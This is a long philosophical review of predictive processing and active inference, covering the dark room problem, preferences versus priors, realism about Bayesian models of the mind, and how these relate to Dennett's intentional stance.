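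A prediction seems able both to describe the world and to guide action, because a system can remove a prediction error either by revising the prediction or by acting. In *Beyond desire?* (Clark, 2020), the philosopher Andy Clark argues that a single kind of state therefore plays the roles of both belief and desire. On his view, desires are webs of prior expectations, some of which bring about actions. In Clark's example from an earlier paper, wanting to drink a glass of water now is predicting that one is drinking it now, and drinking removes the error. Philosophers usually call the broader theory behind this view predictive processing.

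Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, ask why the thirsty person would drink. The person could remove the same error by ceasing to predict that they are drinking, which may well be easier than finding water. If the person has a belief and a desire, the difference in direction of fit determines which should change, but a theory with only predictions needs another way to determine this.

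### The dark room

If brains do nothing but reduce prediction error, people should look for places where nothing happens. A dark, soundproof room with a comfortable seat would be nearly ideal, but most people would find a few hours there very boring and a few weeks unbearable. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces this objection to David Mumford, who remarked in 1992, without meaning it as an objection, that the cortex is striving for perfect prediction, a kind of nirvana in which nothing is surprising.

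Hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, since it just gets worse until the person dies. This is a problem for the obvious reply that the person would get hungry. Klein wrote, in a line quoted by Sun and Firestone, that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it".

Supporters of the theory answer that critics have misunderstood what "surprise" means. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) explains that surprise depends on a creature's generative model, which may include an innate expectation of being hydrated. Suppose a person's model gives a probability of 0.001 to spending all day in the dark, and a bat's model gives it 0.5. No matter how easily each can predict the next minute, the surprisal is 6.9 for the person and 0.7 for the bat, and the person can lower theirs by leaving the dark.

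Another reply appeals to curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that reducing prediction error in the long run requires exploration, which leads people out of dark rooms. Sun and Firestone (2020) object in their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, that nobody has said how long the long run is. They also point out that people replay favourite songs they know by heart, and that a terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip that will be of little use for future predictions.

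### Expecting to be fed

The expectations that lead a person out of the room have to persist despite contrary evidence. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, describe a person whose brain keeps expecting adequate glucose levels throughout a famine. Because the expectation has high precision, prediction error cannot easily change it, and the person looks for food instead of revising the expectation. Some of these optimistic expectations are innate, while others come from habit or from other people. In a hunger striker, an ideological expectation temporarily has higher precision than the expectation of being fed.

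This explains how a system that reduces prediction error could leave the room, but Sun and Firestone worry that it could explain anything else just as easily. They compare it to a dispute about behaviourism. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement explains all behaviour, and the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them. Skinner answered that people find talking to themselves reinforcing. By similar reasoning, one could say that people give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

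Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that it is just as circular to say that people give to charity because they want to be charitable. This is fair, because different combinations of belief and desire can fit the same behaviour. They add that once a theorist has specified an organism's body, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything it does must follow from reducing prediction error in the long run. That would make the theory testable, but Sun and Firestone complain that its supporters don't say which findings would count against it.

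Sun and Firestone also argue that the word "optimistic" reintroduces desires. An optimistic ascetic might predict a day of solitary meditation, while someone else would predict a feast with friends. Each prediction is optimistic only because of what the person wants. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024), a paper from the free energy literature, also objects to the word, because an agent that looked for dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" if it expected to be in one. Supporters could drop the word and say only that some expectations have very high precision.

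But people often confidently expect things they try to prevent. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may take less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. If confident predictions bring about what they predict, expecting to drink too much should make the person drink more. Van de Cruys and colleagues give a special role in action to precise predictions of signals from the muscles and joints, and a forecast about the evening is not one of these. This may be a good answer, but it means that some predictions drive action while others, equally confident, only describe what is likely to happen, which is close to the distinction the theory was supposed to replace.

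### The contaminated water

*A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (Klein, 2021) starts from the philosopher David Lewis's claim that any set of values can go with any set of beliefs. According to Junker and colleagues, Klein objects that predictive processing cannot explain both how people act on their values and how those values change.

Suppose a person's brain predicts, "When I am thirsty, I drink water." To make them drink, the prediction has to persist despite evidence against it. Otherwise, a person who went without water for a long time would conclude that they don't drink when thirsty and stop looking for water. But if they learn that the water is contaminated, the prediction should change at once.

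Adding "unless the water is contaminated" deals with this case, but the person might also be fasting for religious reasons or on hunger strike. The list of exceptions has no obvious end, and nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals. Sun and Firestone add that a prediction with enough exceptions describes what the person does without explaining it.

Keeping values separate from beliefs avoids the need for a list. Suppose relieving thirst is worth 10 points to a person and falling ill is worth −100. When the chance of illness is 0.1%, drinking is worth 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 points. When they learn that the chance is 50%, it is worth 10 − 50 = −40. This one new belief changes what they should do, although they dislike illness no more than before and have no rule about contaminated water. Klein instead says that the desires change, so that the person now prefers bottled drinks to tap water. On either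 account, their other beliefs can still respond to evidence as usual.

Van de Cruys and colleagues would say that no prediction is permanently fixed. Its direction of fit depends on its precision, which the brain learns, and the generative model includes expectations about when to act and when to revise. In their example, a child aims to be brilliant at maths. When she discovers that she is not very good at it, she revises her expectation, which becomes less like a goal and more like a belief. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, also defend the idea that certain predictions motivate people because the brain gives those predictions priority.

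The explanation therefore depends mostly on precision. The precision of "I drink water" has to fall when the water is contaminated but not when water is merely hard to find. Junker and colleagues warn against supposing that the person adjusts the precision to suit their purposes, because that would assume the motivation that the theory is supposed to explain. A supporter of the theory needs to show that ordinary Bayesian learning would produce the right precision in both cases.

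### Reaching for a mug

*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) raises a related problem about a single movement. When a person's hand is at their side but they want it to be holding a mug, one state cannot represent both where the hand is and where they want it to be.

Suppose the mug is 30 cm from the hand. To drive the movement, the prediction that the hand is already at the mug has to outweigh the evidence that it isn't. If the prediction has a precision of 9 and the evidence a precision of 1, the combined estimate is (9 × 30 + 1 × 0)/10 = 27 cm, so the brain represents the hand as nearly at the mug before it has moved. Reversing the precisions gives a more accurate estimate of 3 cm, but the prediction is then too weak to drive the movement. Klein mentions a similar worry, that people would have to hallucinate their goals to reach them, and calls this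 absurd.

According to the theory, the brain temporarily turns down the precision of the evidence while the person moves. Yon and colleagues doubt that this fits experiments in which people track their hand during a reach and correct its path when something unexpectedly disturbs it. Reflexes alone might correct some disturbances, but a correction guided by sight requires a reasonably accurate estimate of where the hand is. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they don't think this could be true of every level.

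They also cite clinical evidence. Some people with drug addictions feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they don't expect to enjoy, and separate mechanisms seem to underlie the expectation and the compulsion. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel a strong urge to do something they believe will have no effect. This evidence does not rule out a theory with only predictions, since one prediction could be about pleasure and another about action. But that theory would have to explain why the two predictions can be so badly mismatched.

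In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) considers the distinction between belief and desire unnecessary and defines desire as an inference about the precision of plans that depends on the person's feelings. Krupnik also separates reflexive active inference from planning. A bacterium moves automatically in response to chemicals and needs no desire to do so. A honeybee can watch another bee's dance to learn where food is and wait until the dance ends before flying. Predictions about the present may be enough to explain the bacterium's movement, but explaining a choice between future actions requires a model of their consequences and a way to rank them.

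### Preferences in a separate table

Yon and colleagues noted that models of planning could restore the distinction between belief and desire. *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) argues that some active inference models already contain it. By "folk psychology" the paper means the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Models of how muscles carry out a movement do not need to include desires, but models of decisions contain terms that represent what an agent desires and how strongly. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with simulated agents that leave a dark room for different reasons. Their models also distinguish the drive for information from the drive for reward, which people often conflate when they talk about wanting.

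Junker and colleagues argue that the literature contains two different theories. In the first, which they call optimistic predictive processing, fixed expectations drive action, as in the replies to the dark room problem. In the second, preference predictive processing, an agent chooses between plans by comparing their expected free energy. They trace this second theory to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues. They argue that only the first theory is anti-Humean.

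Their evidence is how the planning models store information. One table gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world, and another gives the probability that each plan will lead from one state to the next. The agent revises both tables from experience. A third table lists the outcomes the agent prefers, and in the standard models experience does not change this table.

Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue and explores a world in which everything is blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. They call it a Humean creature because its beliefs changed to fit the world while its preference stayed the same.

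The formula for expected free energy shows how the preference could matter later. Suppose the agent's preferred outcomes are red with probability 0.9 and blue with probability 0.1. While every plan leads to blue, all plans have the same risk, and the preference makes no difference. Then the agent finds a door to a room that it thinks is equally likely to be red or blue. Staying has an expected free energy of 2.30 and going through the door has 0.51, so the agent goes through about 86% of the time. If its experience had reversed its preferences to 0.9 for blue, it would go through only 40% of the time. Two agents with identical beliefs about the world would therefore behave differently, as an observer would expect if one wanted red and the other wanted blue.

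The separation also helps explain how people resist temptation. If only prediction drives action, a dieter has to stubbornly predict that she will not eat the cake. In a planning model, she can recognise that the cake would satisfy one of her preferences and still choose a plan that keeps to her diet.

### Is a preference just another prior?

Supporters of active inference often say that these preferences are only beliefs. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write in their 2022 textbook, in a passage quoted by Junker and colleagues, that expected free energy "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". On this view, the agent implicitly believes that it will get what it prefers. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* (2014) similarly treats the outcomes that people "realistically expect (hope)" to reach as prior beliefs, and then calls them goals.

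The reply is correct in form, because the preferences are a probability distribution. But rescaling a list of prices to add up to 1 would not make them forecasts. Junker and colleagues argue that "belief" in this literature is a technical term for any probability distribution, and that what matters is how the agent uses the distribution.

A plan's risk measures the mismatch between the outcomes the agent expects from it and the outcomes the agent prefers. The agent does not use its preferences as forecasts. If it did, every plan's risk would be zero, and the formula could not rank plans by risk.

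The agent also can't choose an action by assuming that its preferred outcomes will happen and inferring what it must have done. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (2020) points out that this would ignore whether the agent can reach its goals. Suppose that someone can either work for a guaranteed wage or buy a lottery ticket with a one in a million chance of winning. Their preferred distribution gives 0.899 to winning, 0.1 to the wage and 0.001 to getting nothing. Winning and getting nothing both imply having bought a ticket, so inferring the action this way would lead the person to buy one 90% of the time. Expected free energy takes the odds of winning into account, so using it would lead them to work 99% of the time.

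However, the reply is more plausible if preferences also change in the way beliefs do. In simulations from 2021, Sajid and colleagues had agents learn their preferences by Bayesian updating, and the agents came to prefer whatever they had observed most often. Junker and colleagues illustrate this with a visitor to an Italian village who picks dishes at random from the menu of the only restaurant. The visitor gets spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that they like it, and orders it more and more. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than their goal learned to seek out the obstacles.

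Familiarity may explain some preferences, but people can also dislike a dish after one bite, get tired of one they used to love, or want something they have never had. Junker and colleagues conclude that supporters must choose whether preferences follow the same updating rule as beliefs. If they do, the two will converge, and the agent will have trouble liking one thing while expecting another. If preferences follow a different rule, the agent has something that works like a desire, even if its designers don't call it one. Most papers on these models don't specify the rule, and Junker and colleagues suggest borrowing one from a theory that represents value separately, such as reinforcement learning.

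### Which versions keep both

Bayesian decision theory keeps the intentional stance's distinction between belief and desire, because it separates probability from utility. Active inference models of planning also keep it if their preferences can stay the same while their beliefs change, as in the blue world. If the agent learns its preferences by counting what it has observed, the model still stores them in a separate table, but the difference between wanting and expecting tends to disappear over time.

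The version that relies only on fixed expectations revises the structure. In this version, saying that the woman wanted crêpes means that her brain predicted, with enough precision to make her look for the van, that she would be eating them. Dewhurst argues that such a theory could lead scientists to revise their concept of desire without requiring anyone to give up everyday talk about what people want.

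The free energy principle does not decide between these versions. Some of its supporters, including Friston at times, have taken it to show that there are no desires or goals, only systems that seem to predict their surroundings. But Junker and colleagues point out that if the principle means only that an observer can describe any lasting system as if it reduced free energy, it leaves open how each system does so. People could then have desires while oil drops have none, even though the principle applies to both.

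## Whether the two accounts compete

The free energy principle may let an observer describe both people and oil drops as if they were performing inference. This leaves open whether brains perform inference in some stronger sense. The answer matters for comparing the two accounts, because someone can use the intentional stance to predict a person's behavior without claiming anything about how that person's brain works.

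### The case for real priors

In *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, Rescorla (2025) defends realism about the best Bayesian models. Realists hold that when such a model explains behaviour well, there is good reason to think that people really have priors and posteriors roughly like those in the model, and that these cause what they perceive and do. Instrumentalists regard the model only as a tool for predicting responses, and conclude that the mind works as if it had the priors.

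Rescorla relies on an argument that many philosophers use to defend belief in subatomic particles. Theories that include the particles explain so much that they are probably at least roughly true. One of Rescorla's examples is a model of how people use their own movement to track their position. People tend to overshoot their destination, especially when the visual signs of movement are poor, and the model explains both facts with a prior that favors slow speeds. Someone who perceives their speed as 80% of its true value will travel 12.5 m before thinking they have gone 10 m. If poorer signals give the prior more influence and perceived speed falls to 50%, they will travel 20 m. Weiss and colleagues had used a similar prior to explain illusions involving stripes and rhombuses.

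The philosopher Ned Block objects that evolution can make animals behave as Bayesian theory recommends without giving them any representation of probability. His example, which Rescorla discusses, is an experiment on pea plants, which have no nervous system with which to represent the odds. Researchers divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, but the level was constant in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high and more in the variable pot when it was low. Favoring the variable pot is sensible when nutrients are scarce. If a plant needs 5 units to survive, for example, a steady 3 units will kill it, but it may survive with an even chance of getting 0 or 6.

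Rescorla replies that the plants respond to how the nutrients actually vary, which doesn't require the plants to estimate probabilities. Nobody has proposed a prior or a likelihood for a pea plant, let alone used one to predict a range of other behaviour. This explains why the peas are a poor candidate for realism, but human perception could still work in some equally un-Bayesian way.

Rescorla's other main argument is more useful here. People's responses change quickly when their surroundings change, and in the direction that a new prior would predict. Suppose two groups judge how far they have travelled in virtual reality, one on trips that average 10 m and the other on trips that average 20 m. After a while, the first group will tend to underestimate a 15 m trip and the second to overestimate it. In an experiment of this kind, people's judgments shifted towards the average even though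 they received no feedback after a few practice trials, so rewards could not have trained them to do this. Realists can explain the shift by saying that the prior has changed. Rescorla thinks instrumentalists have no comparable explanation, because a system that behaves as if it had one prior need not later behave as if it had another.

But a simpler rule would also produce this shift. A person could mix each new impression with a running average of recent ones in a fixed proportion, without tracking how much the distances vary or how reliable their senses are. The Bayesian explanation also predicts that the average should have more influence when the distances are similar to one another or when the signals are poor. Rescorla is right that a working model is better than a vague possibility, but some working alternatives exist. In at least one motion task, Laquitaine and Gardner's switching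 model fitted people's answers better than several Bayesian models did.

### Other ways to handle uncertainty

Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, think philosophers should remain agnostic about whether Bayesian models of the brain are true. They examine what they call the argument from uncertainty. On this argument, brains probably use Bayesian inference because it is a good way to cope with the sparse and noisy signals animals receive. They accept that animals face uncertainty but reject the conclusion, because standard probability theory is only one of several formal ways to represent uncertainty.

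Suppose one coin has come up heads in about 500 of 1,000 tosses, while another may be bent and has never been tossed. A Bayesian might give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, but can revise that probability faster for the untested one. Someone using imprecise probabilities would give a range, perhaps 0.47 to 0.53 for the first coin and 0.1 to 0.9 for the second. In Dempster–Shafer theory, a person can give most of their support to "heads or tails" without dividing it between the two. Colombo and colleagues also discuss possibility theory, ranking theory and quantum probability. They argue that the Bayesian framework is not simpler, more unifying or more rational than its rivals. They suggest that cognitive scientists may often prefer it because statistics and machine learning offer many ready-made tools for using it.

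This argument would be stronger if someone had used a rival framework to predict, say, people's thresholds for sight and touch together from their thresholds for each sense alone. But it identifies a weakness in the realist case. An observer who used a narrow range of probabilities instead of a single one would presumably make almost the same judgments in that experiment. The results therefore support the idea that the brain weights signals by their reliability more than they support any particular theory of how it represents uncertainty.

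Colombo and colleagues criticise realists such as the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who has written that "the brain is literally Bayesian". Hohwy argues partly from the mathematics of free energy. When a brain lowers its free energy by revising a guess, the guess moves closer to the posterior. A brain that starts with a prior, receives evidence and arrives at the posterior has done what Bayes' rule requires. Hohwy concludes that it is performing inference, even though it knows no equations.

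The conclusion follows only if some state of the brain really is a guess about the world. Pearson could calculate a free energy for chemical spots with no reason to think they were guessing. We can check that a heart pumps by measuring blood flow, but to check that a brain guesses, we need neural evidence that later processing uses its activity as a probability.

### Frictionless planes and the moon

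Kirchhoff (2025) argues in *The Idealized Mind* that Bayesian models are idealisations, like frictionless planes in physics or infinite populations in biology. In Kirchhoff's view, no brain literally computes or processes information, just as no real plane is frictionless.

This does not make Kirchhoff an instrumentalist. In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson deny that a theory must be only a tool if it doesn't match reality exactly. The ideal gas law treats molecules as having no size, but it still captures something true about how the pressure of a real gas depends on its temperature. In *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson*, Kirchhoff adds that most models are only partly idealised, and that the worry about truth applies only to the idealised parts.

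One of Kirchhoff's examples is a neuron's average firing rate. Researchers often present a stimulus many times and average the neuron's response across trials. No other neuron receives this average, so Kirchhoff concludes that neurons can't use it to communicate. This is a good objection to theories that rely on such averages, but it is less damaging to a population code, in which the receiving cells add up the spikes that arrive on a single occasion.

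Maley objects in *Comments on The Idealized Mind* that Kirchhoff's reasoning would also imply that no computer computes, since engineers use idealised descriptions to design electronic circuits. A standard model of the nerve impulse is also an idealisation, because it treats voltage as changing smoothly although individual ions carry the charge, but it would be odd to deny that a nerve fibre can be at 45 millivolts. Kirchhoff replies in *Author’s Reply to Corey Maley* that a computer can apply a common formula for detecting edges in images to any chosen precision, but that nervous systems do not compute the formula because it contains idealisations. It is unclear why an approximation should be good enough for the computer but not for the brain. Kirchhoff is more convincing when he says that a successful computational model is not by itself evidence that the brain computes.

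In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston agrees that writing on the free energy principle is full of phrases such as "as if" and "appears to". But he takes them to mark a mathematical equivalence, in which the same equations describe both brain activity and the updating of beliefs under a generative model. He compares this to an astronomer treating the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. Friston considers that description exact for predicting the moon's path, although someone who wanted to land there would need to know about the craters. Similarly, he holds that inference is an exact description of large populations of neurons, at a suitable scale.

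"Exact" seems too strong even for the moon, whose slightly uneven shape has a small effect on its motion. For brains, the equivalence also depends on conditions that critics think living things rarely meet. In *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff compares the free energy principle to Galileo's law of equal heights. Under this law, a ball that rolls down one slope rises to the same height on another if there is no friction or air resistance. The law is valid in an idealised model, even though no real track is perfectly smooth.

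Even an exact equivalence would not show that the brain uses a model, just as equations can describe the moon's path without the moon using them. In *Tools for Thought*, van Es (2021) distinguishes models that scientists make of an organism from models that the organism itself uses, and argues that supporters of the free energy principle often move from one to the other without justification. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reject the charge that supporters confuse the map with the territory. They present the principle as a theory of "inferences of inferences", in which scientists make inferences about systems that they can describe as making inferences too.

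### What "as if" means for the comparison

On an as-if reading, the Bayesian account is much like the intentional stance applied to a brain instead of a person. The theorist works out what the brain ought to infer from its signals, then predicts that it will respond accordingly. The description may fit a system that contains nothing like a belief, and other sets of beliefs and goals may fit that system equally well.

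Dennett allowed a pattern to be real despite many exceptions, as long as it made prediction easier, whereas Friston claims an exact equivalence. An oil drop could therefore meet Friston's standard and still fail Dennett's, if ordinary physics predicts the drop as easily as describing it as a believer does.

On a realist reading, the Bayesian account includes a claim about mechanism that the intentional stance lacks. Dennett's prediction about mathematicians did not depend on what was inside their heads. If people's brains produced the same responses from a fixed list, a realist about priors would be wrong, but an observer's successful predictions from people's beliefs and desires would be unaffected.

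A model can also be true without describing a mechanism. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, point out that philosophers often assume a model relating only inputs to outputs must be a mere tool. As a counterexample, they cite cicadas, whose life cycles last a prime number of years because this makes them coincide less often with other creatures' cycles. A cicada that emerges every 13 years will meet a predator with a four-year cycle only once every 52 years, whereas one that emerges every 12 years could meet it every time. This explains the 13 years without describing how the insect keeps count. A Bayesian model may similarly identify the problem that a person's perception solves and explain why their responses solve it. On this reading, the Bayesian account is close to Dennett's view of beliefs as real patterns, and neither account is a useful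 fiction.

### When the person knows better

Even if the brain performs inference, its estimates may not be the person's beliefs. As Rescorla notes, the activity that Bayesian models describe is often subpersonal. The difference between the brain's estimates and the person's beliefs is clearest when they seem to disagree.

When people lift two objects of equal weight but different size, the smaller one feels heavier. Rescorla cites a Bayesian model that explains this illusion through estimates of relative density. The smaller object still feels heavier after people weigh both on a scale, but an observer would now say that they believe the weights are equal, and would expect them to bet on it.

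If the person's belief that the two objects weigh the same served as the prior for perception, the illusion should almost disappear. Suppose the signals from the hands favour "the small one is heavier" over "they are equal" by 4 to 1, and the scale has made the person 99% sure they are equal. The posterior odds are then 99 to 4 in favour of equality, a probability of about 96%. The small object still feels heavier, so perception does not seem to use this belief.

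One explanation is that perception happens in a separate module with little access to a person's other beliefs. *Literal Perceptual Inference* rejects this view and argues that the person does the inferring, although sometimes unconsciously. Someone who agrees needs another explanation of the illusion, such as that knowing what the objects weigh is poor evidence about how heavy they will feel. The person could then expect the smaller object to feel heavier while believing that it isn't, without contradiction.

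### A horse in the kitchen

De Brigard (2012), in *Predictive memory and the surprising gap*, discusses a problem that Clark had raised. The interpretation that best reduces surprisal for the brain may astonish the person. Suppose someone comes home and finds a horse in the kitchen. Their prior probability for a horse is one in a million. What they see, hear and smell has a probability of 0.5 if there is a horse, but only one in ten billion if there isn't. The posterior odds are therefore about 5,000 to 1 in favour of a horse, so the brain settles on that interpretation even though it amazes the person.

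A guess that there is certainly a horse has a free energy of 14.5, while a guess that there certainly isn't has 23.0, so the horse is the better explanation. But the surprisal of the signals is about 14.5 whatever the brain concludes. This is very high and could partly explain the person's astonishment.

Clark answers that an event can surprise a person even if it is perfectly predictable for the brain. De Brigard finds this unsatisfying, because such mismatches are probably more common than Clark assumes. People often misjudge how frequent things are, and they may update their conscious expectations separately from their brain's priors. In Körding and Wolpert's experiment, for example, participants would presumably have been surprised to hear that the cursor was usually about 1 cm to the right, although their movements already allowed for it.

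Research on memory suggests a way to investigate this. One group of researchers estimated how likely people are to need a memory from records such as two years of *New York Times* headlines, which don't depend on what anyone thinks is frequent. Another predicted people's memory for the sizes of objects from a prior based on participants' own judgments of size. De Brigard asks which kind of prior better predicts false recognition errors. If priors based on people's own judgments do, the gap between person and brain may be smaller than it seems.

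### Graded predictions and ordinary beliefs

People usually say that someone either believes it is raining or doesn't. A Bayesian brain instead assigns a probability to rain. Dewhurst regards this as a crucial difference between predictions and beliefs in the everyday sense.

Converting probabilities into beliefs with a simple threshold, such as 0.95, leads to the lottery paradox. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. Someone who used this threshold would believe of every ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one of them will win.

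Predictions also differ from ordinary beliefs in content. Many concern edges and gradients of light, and even the more abstract ones mix information from several senses with emotional and bodily associations. Clark has called their content "alien" and "opaque". Hohwy is more hopeful that predictions at the higher levels of the hierarchy resemble ordinary beliefs. As a cat walks behind something that partly hides it, different parts of it come into view, but the brain can predict one whole cat throughout. That prediction is closer to what a person would report believing, although it is still a probability and not a sentence.

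Dewhurst concludes that scientists may need new terms for the states inside the brain, but that everyday talk of belief will survive even if none of those states turn out to be beliefs. Suppose a colleague walks towards the office fridge. Someone who saw her put chocolate in it that morning, and has just heard her say she fancies a snack, can predict that she will take out the chocolate. If they also know she is kind, they can predict that she will offer them some. These predictions draw on her habits and character as well as her beliefs, and they work whether or not any part of her brain corresponds to the sentence "there is chocolate in the fridge". Talking about people's minds can also make people more predictable, because they feel pressure to live up to what others say about them.

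Dewhurst thinks that beliefs are real, but that they consist of broad patterns in what people do, so it is a mistake to look for them inside the head. This is close to Dennett's view. If realists about Bayesian models treat explanatory success as a reason to think priors are real, they should also treat the everyday success of explanations that mention beliefs as a reason to think beliefs are real. Dewhurst has some sympathy with this argument, but denies that beliefs in the everyday sense should have an explanatory role in a scientific theory of cognition.

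### Four possible relations

The Bayesian account could be the same kind of description as the intentional stance, describe a mechanism underlying it, explain why it works, or compete with it. Some of these relations are compatible. For example, a description of the mechanism could also explain why the stance works. Different versions of the hypothesis could relate to the stance differently. The table applies each relation to the waiter who lunges for a falling glass despite knowing it is unbreakable.

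| Relation | How it would explain the lunge |
|---|---|
| Same kind of description | One set of beliefs and goals fits the waiter, and another fits the system that moved the arm |
| Mechanism beneath the stance | Circuits estimated the glass's path and moved the hand before the waiter's knowledge could affect it |
| Explanation of why the stance works | Inference usually makes people act on what they know, but this time it ran without a relevant fact |
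| Rival | The brain predicted a hand under the glass, and no belief or desire was involved |

### The same kind of description

Anyone who regards Bayesian models as mere tools for prediction is committed to something like this view, and van Es defends treating the free energy principle as such a tool. The best argument for the view is that the two methods are so similar, since both predict what a system will do by assuming that it responds sensibly.

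The main difficulty for an as-if description is explaining why its predictions still hold in new conditions. If people correctly combine a familiar prior with an unfamiliar signal on the first attempt, the description may predict this, but it does not explain how they do it.

An experiment on mice could provide evidence against the view that the prior is only a convenient description. Findling and colleagues decoded a prior from many regions of the mouse brain but did not alter it. Suppose experimenters could stimulate neurons in these regions to shift the prior towards the right. If the mouse then chose the right more often when the screen was blank, but not when the pattern was clear, the prior would correspond to something in the mouse that experimenters can change, with the effects that Bayes' rule predicts.

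### A mechanism beneath the stance

Rescorla and Hohwy both hold that the brain really performs Bayesian inference, and nothing in Dennett's account of belief rules this out. The best argument that it does is that a change in priors explains how people adapt to new surroundings without feedback. A detailed mechanism would also explain the intelligence that the intentional stance presupposes, which Dennett called a loan of intelligence. As Rescorla points out, neuroscientists who study how neurons carry priors already assume that priors exist, but they could be mistaken.

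Connecting the mechanism to the person is much harder. A complete theory of how the brain locates a hand would not explain what makes it true that a passenger believes the train leaves from platform 4. Constant, Clark and Friston (2021) argue in *Representation Wars* that under active inference a brain can contain both representational and non-representational processes. They count a process as representational if it is about something and has conditions under which it succeeds or fails. If they are right, some of a person's behaviour may come from processes that do not resemble belief.

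If altering the supposed prior had no effect on choices, or if people always needed feedback before they could use an old prior with a new signal, that would count against a Bayesian mechanism. Such a result would refute the model for that task, but other tasks might still involve Bayesian inference.

### Why the stance works

A Bayesian mechanism for locating hands and glasses might do little to explain why we can predict what people do from their beliefs and desires. *Metaphysics of the Bayesian Mind* makes a more ambitious connection when it discusses John Anderson's model of how people sort things into categories. Anderson assumed that the purpose of sorting is to predict unobserved features, such as whether a dog that looks like a Labrador will be friendly. The best way to sort for that purpose matched several findings about how people sort.

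Different algorithms could approximate the same ideal. The paper argues that the ability they share, to reason as one ought to, is essential to belief, whereas mistakes and quirks are not. People take longer to recognise some valid forms of argument than others, for example, but a creature with the opposite pattern could still have beliefs. If this is right, an observer who assumes people are rational is relying on something all believers share. This would partly answer the question Dennett left open of how the machinery in people's heads makes the strategy work.

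However, the paper simply assumes that Bayesian rules are the right standard for reasoning. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* adds that the models appeal to approximations, so their success may not show that people meet Bayesian standards. Good inference is also not enough to make someone predictable, since a person with a bizarre prior and bizarre goals could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still baffle everyone. The explanation therefore also has to show why people mostly have the expectations and goals that others would guess, perhaps because they share a world and an evolutionary history. The intentional stance also works on chess programs, so a system need not be Bayesian to be predictable in this way.

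If Bayesian inference makes people predictable, the intentional stance should work best where their reasoning is closest to Bayesian. Researchers could test this by asking observers to use what people know and want to predict their choices in many tasks. If the observers did just as well when people ignored Bayes' rule as when they followed it, something else would have to explain the observers' success.

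### Rivals

Clark and Hohwy have suggested that predictive processing may conflict with everyday ideas about belief and desire. The conflict is sharpest for philosophers who think everyday psychology is a theory of what is inside the head. According to Dewhurst, both sides of an older debate assumed this. Jerry Fodor thought the head contains states corresponding to beliefs and desires, while Paul Churchland thought it does not and that science should abandon the concepts.

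The best argument that the two accounts compete is that the states they describe are so different. Ordinary beliefs are all-or-nothing and separate from desires, while predictions are graded and, in some versions of the theory, serve as both beliefs and desires. If both accounts describe the same inner states, at least one must be wrong.

But this argument does not apply to the intentional stance, which is not a theory of inner states. Dewhurst compares everyday psychology to everyday physics, which includes several false assumptions but still lets people predict how objects will behave in ordinary conditions. The stance also has few alternatives outside the laboratory, since nobody can yet predict from a model of a passenger's brain that the passenger will walk to platform 4.

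The case that the two accounts compete would be weaker if neuroscientists found states high in the brain's hierarchy that had the content of ordinary beliefs and guided both speech and action, whatever the person wanted. It would be stronger if a Bayesian model of someone's brain could predict their everyday choices better than friends who knew the person's beliefs and desires.
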